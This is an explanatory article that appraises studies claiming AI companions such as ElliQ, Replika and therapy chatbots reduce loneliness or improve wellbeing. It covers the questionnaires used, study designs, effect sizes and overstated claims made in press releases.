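# How trustworthy are studies claiming that AI companions improve wellbeing?

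## The products, the claims and how wellbeing is measured

AI companions are chatbots and robots that companies offer for conversation, companionship or emotional support. They range from furry robotic animals in nursing homes to phone apps in which people have a friendship or romance with an invented character. Their makers, some public agencies and some researchers say that these products make people less lonely or improve their mental health. Some of the claims are modest, but New York State's Office for the Aging made a very large one when it announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" among older people with a talking tabletop robot.

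Studies of AI companions cover quite different products, and researchers use "wellbeing" to mean several different things. We may therefore learn very little about a chatbot on a teenager's phone from a good result for a robotic seal in a care home.

### The products

Robotic pets have the longest research history. The best known are Sony's robot dog AIBO and Paro, a soft robotic seal. People stroke and talk to the robots, which respond with movement and sound but don't hold conversations. Researchers have tested them mostly on older people in care homes.

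Talking robots include Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, and BOCCO emo, a small Japanese household robot. A robot's speech need not come from AI. In the trial described in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), older people in and around Tokyo left voice messages with BOCCO emo. Trained human operators working in shifts wrote sympathetic replies, which the robot read aloud. The robot also delivered messages from relatives and reminded its owners to take their medicine. Researchers classify this as a social robot, although much of the conversation was with people.

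Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the Chinese XiaoIce run on a phone or computer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) distinguishes them from ordinary AI assistants because they give empathetic rather than neutral responses, have no specific task to finish, and are designed to sustain a long-term bond.

Wellness and therapy chatbots are designed for a specific task. Wysa leads the user through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on habits of thought, as Woebot did until its maker withdrew the app in 2025. Woebot's staff wrote its replies in advance, so it worked very differently from a chatbot that composes each answer afresh.

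Many people also use general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for company, although nobody designed them mainly for that. Whether they count as AI companions depends on the definition. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, and its examples range from ChatGPT to stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to three-year-olds. A definition based on what the developer offers would exclude ChatGPT. Both definitions are reasonable, but they cover very different groups of users.

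### How many people use them

Published figures vary in large part because studies define AI companion use differently. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". To qualify, a person had to use a chatbot at least occasionally and to have used it in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which included companionship when lonely and amusing oneself.

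The detailed tables from Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, suggest that the group's use of AI was less intimate than it first appears. Of the 1,000 people who qualified, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. ChatGPT had been used by 83%, and Character.AI by 8%. When asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% chose "just a tool", like a search engine or calculator, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. When a later question asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, so the wording matters here too. Since 27% of adult internet users qualified for the survey, the 20% who had used AI when lonely represent about 5% of adult internet users, which is probably the better estimate of how many had turned to AI out of loneliness.

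Pew Research Center found something similar when it asked about companionship directly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and about half of them used chatbots at all. Pew's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) shows that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Another Pew chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that adults under 30 are about twice as likely as adults overall to use chatbots for emotional support.

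Young people report more companion use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Higher figures usually come from looser definitions of use. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives 77% for American teenagers, but that is the share who have ever used AI in their free time for any purpose.

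Counts of app users are even harder to interpret. De Freitas lists over 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. The figures are undated, and only Character.AI's is specified as active users, so some totals may include accounts that were opened once and forgotten while others leave them out.

### What "wellbeing" stands for

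Most of these studies measure wellbeing with questionnaires that participants fill in about themselves. Three of these questionnaires appear often.

| Questionnaire | Sample item | Period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, version 3 | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | None stated | 20 items, total 20 to 80; higher is lonelier |
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Last two weeks | 5 items, total 0 to 25, or 0 to 100 after multiplying by four; higher is better |
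| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | "Feeling down, depressed or hopeless" | Last two weeks | 9 items, total 0 to 27; higher is more depressed |

On the UCLA scale, people answer each question with never, rarely, sometimes or always, for one to four points. For some questions, such as "How often do you feel close to people?", a higher rating means less loneliness, so researchers reverse those ratings before adding up the points. In its guide to the *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, SPARQtools tells users to average the ratings instead, which turns a total of 46 into 2.3. The scale also has short forms, including a three-item one designed for telephone surveys, according to UCLA's list of versions. Murayama and Takase used the three-item form (3 to 12 points) to decide who was lonely enough to join their study and the full scale to measure the outcome. Scores from two studies that used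 "the UCLA scale" are therefore directly comparable only if both used the same version and scoring method.

The five statements of the WHO-5 cover good spirits, calm, energy, restful sleep and interest in daily life. None mentions other people, so someone's score can rise because they sleep better, even if they are as lonely as before. WHO (2024) suggests a cut-off of 50 on the 100-point version, below which a person may need further assessment for a condition such as depression.

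The PHQ-9 covers symptoms of depression, including poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating. The version in the University of Washington's *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* scores each answer from zero points for "not at all" to three for "nearly every day". A high score is a reason to see a clinician, but it does not establish a diagnosis, since bereavement or a physical illness can produce many of the same answers.

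Studies often measure several other outcomes. Murayama and Takase also recorded self-rated health, contact with friends and relatives, trust in other people and how often participants laughed. Any of these might appear as "wellbeing" in a press release. So might satisfaction with the product, although people can like a product that doesn't reduce their loneliness.

It is also important to distinguish momentary loneliness from lasting loneliness. Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels right now, and researchers typically measure it with a quick rating just before and just after a session with the product. Lasting loneliness is how lonely a person generally feels over weeks or months, and researchers usually measure it with the UCLA scale. Russell (1996), in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, found a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores a year apart, where 1 would mean that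 everyone had kept their relative position exactly. So the scale measures something fairly stable about a person's life. A phone call from a friend can lower momentary loneliness within minutes without changing the UCLA score.

The scale has two drawbacks for studying AI companions. It sets no time period, so participants in a four-week trial have to decide for themselves how far back "how often" goes. It was also written before people had chatbots to talk to. Several items mention people ("How often do you feel that there are people you can talk to?"), but the item about lacking companionship does not, so a contented Replika user who sees nobody for weeks could truthfully answer "never" to it. The score alone cannot show whether that user is less lonely or just counts the chatbot as companionship.

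### Study designs

The simplest design is the user survey, in which researchers ask people who already use a product what it does for them. In the Elon questionnaire, for example, companion users rated how often they feel better, comforted or worse after talking to AI. Such answers are good evidence of what current users believe, but they leave out people who tried the product and stopped using it. They also depend on users' judgments of how they would have felt without it, which nobody can observe.

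A before-and-after study measures the same people before they get the product and again after they have used it for some time, so it doesn't rely on their memory of how they felt before. But the scores may change for other reasons, such as a new season or a visit from a grandchild. They may also change because of a statistical effect called regression to the mean. If researchers recruit people because they score as lonely, they catch some of them in an unusually bad week, and the group's average loneliness score will tend to fall by the second measurement even without the product.

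In a correlational study, researchers compare people who use companions a lot with people who use them little or not at all, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Gallup's researchers asked young people about AI companionship and loneliness, and warned, in a passage that Gault quotes, that the answers could not show whether young people turn to AI because they are lonely, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether some other circumstance explains both. Researchers can adjust for age, income and anything else they measured, and they can follow the same people for months to see whether the use or the loneliness came first. Neither method accounts for differences that nobody recorded.

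A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives the product. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average, even in things nobody measured, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from something that happened after the assignment. Murayama and Takase used a computer-generated sequence to assign 73 people living alone to either four weeks with the robot or a group without one. Five dropped out, and the other 68 completed the questionnaires at the start and end. Participants knew which group they were in. A dummy pill can hide this in a drug trial, but there is no obvious equivalent for a robot.

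A trial can only show whether the product did better or worse than what the comparison group got. A waitlist control group gets nothing during the study and the product afterwards. The Tokyo study roughly followed this design, as the researchers offered the comparison group four weeks with the robot once the study was over. An active control group gets another activity that takes similar time and attention, such as keeping a journal.

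A preregistration is a public record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis, made before the researchers see the data. Without one, a team that measures eight things can write its paper around whichever improved, and readers won't know. Murayama and Takase had registered their trial, so they had to say that the question about laughter was not in the original plan and that they were treating it as exploratory.

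### Effect size and confidence interval

Suppose a trial ends with the companion group scoring 3 points lower on the UCLA scale than the control group. Three points is what results when a person answers "rarely" instead of "sometimes" to three of the twenty questions. To judge whether that is much, and to compare it with a trial that used some other questionnaire, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is the effect size, d. With a standard deviation of 10, which is the value Murayama and Takase assumed when planning their trial,

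d = 3 / 10 = 0.3.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that the average person in the companion group is less lonely than about 62% of the control group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%, so the two groups still largely overlap. The Tokyo team had planned for a difference of 7 points, or a d of 0.7, which is a lot to expect from four weeks with any product.

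The 3 points are an estimate, and a different sample of participants would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the trial 100 times and calculated the range each time, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true difference. The range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation times the square root of 2/n.

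With 50 people in each group, the standard error is 10 × √(2/50) = 2 points, and the interval runs from 3 − 4 = −1 to 3 + 4 = 7, or from −0.1 to 0.7 in terms of d. The trial is compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit, or slight harm. With 200 people in each group, the standard error falls to 1 point and the interval narrows to between 1 and 5. The estimate is 3 points in both cases, but only the larger trial gives much reason to think that the true difference is above zero.

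## Testimony, momentary relief and lasting change

A headline that a product "reduces loneliness" can refer to any of three findings. Users may say that the product has made them less lonely, which is testimony. They may rate themselves less lonely right after a session than right before it, which is momentary relief. Or they may be less lonely weeks or months later than they would have been without the product, which is lasting change.

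Testimony doesn't establish momentary relief, because users can only guess how they would have felt without the product. They may just be fond of it, or may credit it with an improvement that had another cause. Even when momentary relief is real, it doesn't establish lasting change. If loneliness returns the way hunger does after a meal, a nightly chat could lower it every evening for a year and still leave the person just as lonely each afternoon.

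### What users say

New York's claim of a "95% reduction in loneliness" is an example of testimony. In May 2022, the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) announced that it would give older residents more than 800 ElliQ robots, which start conversations several times a day, tell jokes, play games and remind people to take their medicine. The 95% figure appeared in the headline of a joint press release from NYSOFA and the robot's Israeli maker, Intuition Robotics, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023).

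Taken literally, the figure makes little sense, because someone who scored 50 on the UCLA scale would have to fall to 2.5, and the lowest possible score is 20. The agency seems to have found that 95% of the users who answered a survey reported some reduction. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) attributed that version to Greg Olsen, the agency's acting director. Earlier the same month, WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) reported him as saying that the programme had produced a 95% reduction in loneliness. The share of people who felt some improvement had become a measure of how much they improved. Newsday, the trade site Robotics 24/7 and the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics, repeated the stronger version. After making the claim, the maker's *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) asks "What does that mean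 exactly?" and answers with figures on how often people used the robot.

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) is a more careful account. It reports that New York's figure came from 107 people who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days. Some of them also took part in a larger survey, which the article describes in more detail. In that survey, Intuition Robotics put seven short questions to 278 users in several programmes, all with at least 30 days of use, and 173 answered. The robot itself presented the questions, which may have discouraged criticism.

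The company and the journal article give different results for these 173 people. Andruszkiewicz (2023), in *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, reported that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9% of them. Broadbent and colleagues report that 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they were less lonely in the robot's company. Neither source explains the difference. When asked about their quality of life, 74% said it was "better" or "very much better", and the figure rose to 90% when the researchers included "somewhat better". The company probably counted a similarly mild answer about loneliness as a reduction. If so, about 28 people gave that answer, the difference between 166 (95.9%) and 138 (80%).

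Broadbent and colleagues found that the 105 people who didn't answer had used the robot on fewer days than those who answered, so they may well have got less from it. If we count all 105 as unhelped, the company's figure falls to 166 out of 278, or 60%, and the journal's to 138 out of 278, or 50%. That assumption is deliberately harsh, since the robot surely helped some of them. If it had helped all of them, the journal's figure would be 87%. So somewhere between half and nearly nine-tenths of the people asked would have agreed. The company didn't ask anyone who gave the robot up in the first month, so we can't tell from the survey whether it helped them.

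The main problem is that the survey had no baseline or control group, and a perfect response rate would not have fixed that. The question was also about how people felt when the robot was with them, so a widow could truthfully agree and still be as lonely overall as she was a year earlier.

Individual stories have the same difficulty, though some are more persuasive than others. Fry interviewed Dorothy Elicati, 84, whose husband had died the previous November. After four months with ElliQ, she wondered whether she "could have made it" without it. But grief often changes during the first year even without a robot. Marie Defrancesco, 82, had been lonely for six years, since her sister's death. Visits from a health worker and a robotic dog had helped, but she felt that the real change came with ElliQ, and her friends noticed it too. A change after six years of loneliness is harder to attribute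 to the passage of time. Still, the two women are probably not typical users, because Fry was reporting on a robot that "changed her life".

The word "randomized" also changed its meaning. Andruszkiewicz called the people surveyed "a randomized group of users". At most this means that the company chose at random whom to ask, which would make the sample more representative but wouldn't show whether the robot had any effect. A year later Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, told readers of a robotics trade magazine that the study had "randomized controls", though it had no controls. Demaitre attributes the remark to Elizabeth Broadbent, the journal article's first author, but also quotes her as saying that the company had primarily run the study and that a randomised controlled trial was the next step. She and her coauthors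 call for such trials in the article too, and nobody has yet published the results of one for ElliQ. In a research paper, *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024) cite the survey as a study of 173 users in which 80% felt less lonely, without mentioning the 105 who didn't reply.

The most serious benefit users have credited to a companion app is preventing suicide. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. They emailed people chosen at random from a list of the app's users in late 2021, and gave each participant a $20 gift card for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes. Thirty of the students, or 3%, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting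 suicide. In the abstract, the researchers describe this as halting "suicidal ideation", but many people who think about suicide never attempt it.

These thirty statements are good evidence that some people in a crisis talk to Replika and believe that it kept them alive. Nobody had asked the students about suicide, so the answers weren't prompted by a leading question, and a direct question might have turned up more. But the statements can't show what would have happened without Replika, because a suicidal crisis can also pass for other reasons. They also can't show whether the app prevents more suicides than it contributes to. Anyone who died could not answer the survey, and anyone who left within a month because the app made things worse was not eligible.

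The paper's title also refers to mitigating loneliness, but the researchers measured loneliness only once. After at least a month with the app, 90% of the students scored as lonely on a standard questionnaire, although half described Replika as a friend or companion. These figures could mean that the app attracts lonely people, makes people lonelier, or has helped them a little. Maples and colleagues say that they can't tell whether loneliness drew the students to Replika. They also warn of selection bias and report that 36.7% of the students described no positive outcome. Later papers can easily omit these cautions when they cite the survey. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) lists "even suicide prevention" among the promising outcomes of recent research, citing this survey among other sources.

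App reviews are another form of testimony. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) analysed them in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a Harvard Business School working paper that contains the best-known experiments on companion chatbots. In the first two of its six studies, they looked for loneliness in what users wrote. In study 1 they examined 3,201 conversations with Cleverbot, one of the oldest companion apps, and confirmed that users expressed loneliness in about 5% of them. Those conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the rest. In study 2 they found that loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave 4.73 stars on average, compared with 3.96 from the others.

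Replika may have received the extra stars because it relieved loneliness, but lonely people may also be more generous reviewers, and people it didn't help may have deleted it without leaving a review. According to the working paper, the ratings are not evidence of causality. De Freitas was bolder in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. He wrote "The implication is clear" and concluded that people who used the apps specifically to relieve loneliness got more out of them.

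### How people feel straight after a session

The other four studies are experiments, and they are much stronger evidence. The researchers preregistered all of them and published the data and code.

In study 3, the team recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned each of them one of five ways to spend 15 minutes. Some talked to "Jessie", a companion chatbot the team had built on GPT-3. Others talked to Jessie posing as a human, talked to another participant, watched YouTube, or did nothing. In study 5, the team recruited 1,479 people and gave each of them 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4: a caring companion, a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar.

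Participants answered the three-item UCLA loneliness scale before and after, with responses from 0 to 100. The questions were about how they felt at that moment, so the scale measured momentary loneliness here.

| Study | 15 minutes with | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| 3 | Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
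| 3 | Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| 3 | YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| 3 | Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| 5 | Companion chatbot | 492 | 36.3 | 27.5 | −8.7 |
| 5 | Formal assistant | 441 | 35.8 | 33.7 | −2.1 |
| 5 | Arithmetic and grammar bot | 448 | 36.6 | 37.1 | +0.5 |

The claim that gets most attention, that a companion relieves loneliness as well as a person does and better than YouTube, comes from Study 3, but its groups are too small to show either. We can calculate a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the chatbot's effect and the human partner's, using the averages and test statistics in the working paper. It runs from about 7 points in the human's favour to about 6 in the chatbot's, so the true effects might be equal, or one might be far larger than the other. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is 3.7 points, with an interval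 from about −1 to 8. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant for the chatbot and narrowly missed significance for YouTube, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two.

The study had other weaknesses. The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing a comprehension check, most of them on one confusing question, although the results held when those people were included. Anyone who waited more than a minute for a human partner was sent to the chatbot posing as a human instead, so assignment to groups was not fully random. The researchers also left out of the analysis the 63% of people in that condition who didn't believe they were talking to a human.

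Study 5 is a better test. All three groups spent the same time typing to the same underlying model and answered the loneliness questions twice, so regression to the mean, or simply having something to do, should have affected them about equally. The companion still lowered loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant (d = 0.38) and 9.2 points more than the arithmetic bot (d = 0.50). These effect sizes are larger than the usual method would give, because the researchers divided by the spread of the changes instead of the spread of the scores. The usual method gives about 0.3 for the comparison with the arithmetic bot, which is still a real effect for a fifteen-minute conversation.

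When people rate their loneliness before and after a chat, the first set of questions may get them thinking about loneliness and looking for an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues addressed this in study 6, in which 713 people answered the questions only after the chat. Those who had talked to the companion had an average loneliness rating of 25.6, against 36.9 for those who had used the arithmetic bot (d = 0.40), so the first set of questions had not created the effect. Participants could still guess what the researchers hoped to find, because they were asked about loneliness right after talking to a friendly chatbot.

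The researchers attribute the drop in loneliness to the companion making people feel heard. In study 5, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the arithmetic bot 12. The team then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between groups is explained by a third variable. Feeling heard accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's perceived competence did.

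This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the relief itself. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so we can be fairly confident that something about the companion's manner caused the difference. But whether they felt heard was not randomly assigned. They rated that after the chat, at the same sitting as their loneliness, and someone who had enjoyed the conversation might give generous answers to both. The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that two rival explanations, talking about oneself and being distracted, are each not enough on their own to account for the relief. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar by De Freitas, the chatbot lowered loneliness more than writing in a journal did.

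Sasin also reports that the loneliest people benefited most. This would be important if it held up, since they most need help. But high initial loneliness scores have more room to drop, and regression to the mean inflates the improvement, so this pattern can appear even when a product helps everyone equally.

### Whether the relief lasts

Study 4 extended the research from a single session to seven days. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations, and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. The control group only answered the loneliness questions, once a day, which took about a minute and a half. 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group completed the week. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

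The relief came back every day. Averaged over the week, loneliness was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and then held fairly steady, so people didn't seem to tire of the chatbot within a week. After their chats, the chatbot group were less lonely than the controls, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days.

But this compares people who had just finished a pleasant conversation with people who hadn't had one. To find out whether the chatbot had any effect beyond the session, we need to compare the controls with the chatbot group before their daily chat. The working paper's statistics allow a rough estimate. The controls scored a little over 5 points higher than the chatbot group did after chatting, so they averaged about 36. The chatbot group averaged 36.6 before chatting, so they were about as lonely as the controls when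 they came back each day.

Loneliness fell over the week in both the chatbot group and the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. Without a control group, the chatbot would have appeared to cause the whole decline.

In the To Vima article, De Freitas describes "an average reduction of 16 percentage points over the course of the week", but the drop from 36.6 to 30.7 is 5.9 points on the 100-point scale, or 16% of the starting value. It is also the average change during a 15-minute session, not over the week.

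The journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* has the same title as the working paper, but its abstract is more exact. In the working paper's abstract, the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The published abstract has "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", and Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes a passage from the new version that also refers to "momentary feelings of loneliness".

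To find lasting change, researchers have to measure loneliness well away from any session and compare users with people who didn't have the product. The few trials that have done this have had conflicting results. Students at the University of British Columbia were in a better mood after talking to a chatbot but no less lonely after two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which Replika users were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months, even though the control group had access to counselling and took part in mental health activities.

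## What chatbot users are compared with

A randomised trial measures the difference between two groups, so its result depends partly on what the comparison group did. In the Harvard experiments, the same companion chatbot had a bigger advantage over an arithmetic bot than over a formal assistant.

To rule out an explanation, researchers have to make sure it applies equally to both groups. If everyone waits four weeks and answers the same questionnaires, neither the wait nor the questionnaires can explain why one group ends up less lonely. Anything that happens only to the chatbot group is still a possible explanation, such as the conversation itself or having something to do every evening.

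| The comparison group | What this rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on a waitlist | The passage of time, regression to the mean, repeated questionnaires | The chatbot, a daily routine, the researchers' attention, hopes of improvement, or the effect of being told to wait |
| Carries on as usual | The same as a waitlist | The same as a waitlist, except for being told to wait |
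| Does another activity | Much of the routine and attention as well | The chatbot, or some good or harm that the other activity does |
| Talks to a person | Most of what any friendly conversation offers | Whatever people offer that chatbots don't, or the reverse |

Comparing a chatbot with a human partner is a much harder test than comparing it with a waitlist, because it shows whether the chatbot can stand in for a person. A chatbot that does worse than a person could still be much better than nothing. Beating a waitlist, even by a wide margin, doesn't show that a chatbot helps more than another activity, such as doing a crossword.

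### Waitlists

Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College compared chatbot users with people on a waitlist in the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies, published in March 2025. According to The Mental Elf, a blog that appraises mental health research, the participants were 210 adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For a month, 106 of them could use the chatbot, Therabot, on their phones, while the rest waited.

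Therabot users did better than people on the waitlist on all three kinds of symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in mental health care, adds that the improvement was still present after two months. So there is good evidence that people with these conditions do better with Therabot than on a waiting list.

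Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) publicised an average 51% fall in symptoms among Therabot users with depression. This is a before-and-after figure, so it includes any improvement they would have made without Therabot. To estimate Therabot's effect, we have to subtract the improvement in the waitlist group.

Dartmouth also reports that users could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional, but the trial had no comparison group treated by a professional. Cavalera and colleagues point this out and add that both participants and staff knew who had the chatbot.

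Subtracting the waitlist group's improvement can remove most of a chatbot's apparent benefit, as Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) found in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*. They randomly assigned 285 adults in Hong Kong to a waitlist or to ten daily chatbot sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, on topics such as stress, anger and loneliness. Psychologists and trained wellbeing staff wrote everything the chatbot said, and users replied by choosing from a list of options. The team measured overall wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10.

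| | Before | Day 11 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 5.97 | 6.19 | 6.67 |
| Waitlist group | 6.09 | 6.04 | 6.62 |

By day 21, wellbeing had risen by 0.70 points (d = 0.51) in the chatbot group and by 0.53 points in the waitlist group. Without the waitlist for comparison, the chatbot group's rise would look like a respectable success. The difference between the groups was d = 0.12 on day 11 and 0.06 on day 21, and neither was statistically significant. Because the chatbot group started slightly lower, comparing the two improvements is a little fairer, but the chatbot's advantage is still only 0.27 points on day 11 and 0.17 on day 21.

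Loneliness rose in both groups, by 0.61 points among the chatbot users and 1.04 points on the waitlist, and by day 21 the two groups were equally lonely. A before-and-after study of this chatbot without a control group would probably have found both a benefit and a harm, even though most of the change in each case also happened to people who didn't have the chatbot.

The paper's abstract lists a gain in overall wellbeing of d = 0.22 after ten days among the improvements the chatbots caused. But that figure is the change within the chatbot group, and the difference from the waitlist group at that point was about half as large.

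Tong and colleagues suggest that people on the waitlist may have improved because they found help elsewhere. They were free to download another app, but the researchers didn't ask whether they had. If many did, the trial underestimated the chatbot's effect.

Psychotherapy researchers have worried more about the opposite problem, that being put on a waiting list could leave people worse off than if they had never heard of the trial, making the treatment look better than it is. Someone who knows that help is coming in two months has a reason to put off seeing a doctor or joining a club, and may be disappointed at having to wait.

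In *Waiting List May Be a Nocebo Condition in Psychotherapy Trials*, Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014) combined trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. They found that people on waitlists were less likely to improve than people in control groups that got no treatment. A nocebo is something that makes people feel worse because of what they expect. The evidence was fairly weak, because it relied partly on comparing people from different trials, and the difference was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for unfavourable trials that may not have been published.

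The Hong Kong trial may be an example. Tong and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use online self-care in the coming week. On a seven-point scale, the average rose from 3.49 to 3.99 in the chatbot group over the first ten days, and fell from 3.64 to 3.11 in the waitlist group. This was the largest difference between the groups on any outcome (d = 0.59), and about half of it came from the fall in the waitlist group.

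The researchers conclude that putting people on a waitlist seems to have weakened their intention to look after themselves. A simpler explanation is that one of the questions was about using "the web-based mental well-being intervention", which people on the waitlist knew they couldn't use yet. On either explanation, the chatbot accounts for only about half of the difference.

Researchers can have the comparison group carry on as usual, so that nobody is told to wait. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, did this in a preregistered experiment with French adults. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365, far more than in any other trial in this section.

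The AI group ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and with more depressive feelings than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated the AI conversations as pleasant. We might have expected such a comparison to favour the AI, since the AI group also gets any benefit of having a daily activity.

This finding deserves the same scrutiny as a favourable one. Only the AI group had to talk about personal matters every day, and Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong rumination. Keeping a diary might also prolong it. The experiment is strong evidence that the assignment as a whole did harm on average, but a third group that kept a diary would have helped show how much of that harm came from the AI.

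### Another daily activity

In robot studies, an active control group may get a toy or a switched-off robot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) gave its control group word games.

Researchers recruited 183 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The other spent the same time on Wordle, Connections and the New York Times Mini Crossword. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the task, and one researcher interviewed everyone over Zoom on the first and last days.

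This is a well-matched comparison. Both groups typed on their own, got the same pay and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. They also dropped out at similar rates, which left 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group.

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the Replika and word-game groups in lasting loneliness, measured with the 20-item UCLA scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. They also found none in social health, measured with a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. But with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The word games may also have helped people, in which case Replika could be better than nothing even if it was no better than the games.

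The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5), and again on day 14. If Replika had been satisfying people's need for company, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps talking to a chatbot reminded them of the company they lacked. But the difference had disappeared by day 21, and the researchers had tested several outcomes at several points, so it may also have been chance.

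People who thought of Replika as more humanlike also tended to report that it had affected their social lives more, with a correlation of 0.52. Guingrich and Graziano treat this as a clue to how chatbots influence human relationships. But people who thought of the word games as more humanlike also tended to report a greater effect on their social lives, with a correlation of 0.33, and games like Wordle are unlikely to have changed many friendships. At least part of the pattern probably comes from how people answer questionnaires, particularly since those who found Replika more humanlike didn't score differently on social health.

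### A human partner

Cavalera and colleagues describe a trial with 104 women who had anxiety disorders and lived in conflict zones. Some got daily support from a chatbot called Friend, and the others had three one-hour sessions a week with a psychologist. Anxiety fell in both groups, but more among the women who saw a psychologist.

The trial is good evidence that Friend can't fully replace intensive therapy. It is harder to tell whether Friend helped at all, because every woman in the trial got either Friend or intensive therapy, which left no untreated group for comparison. The fall in anxiety among Friend's users therefore has the same weaknesses as any other before-and-after result.

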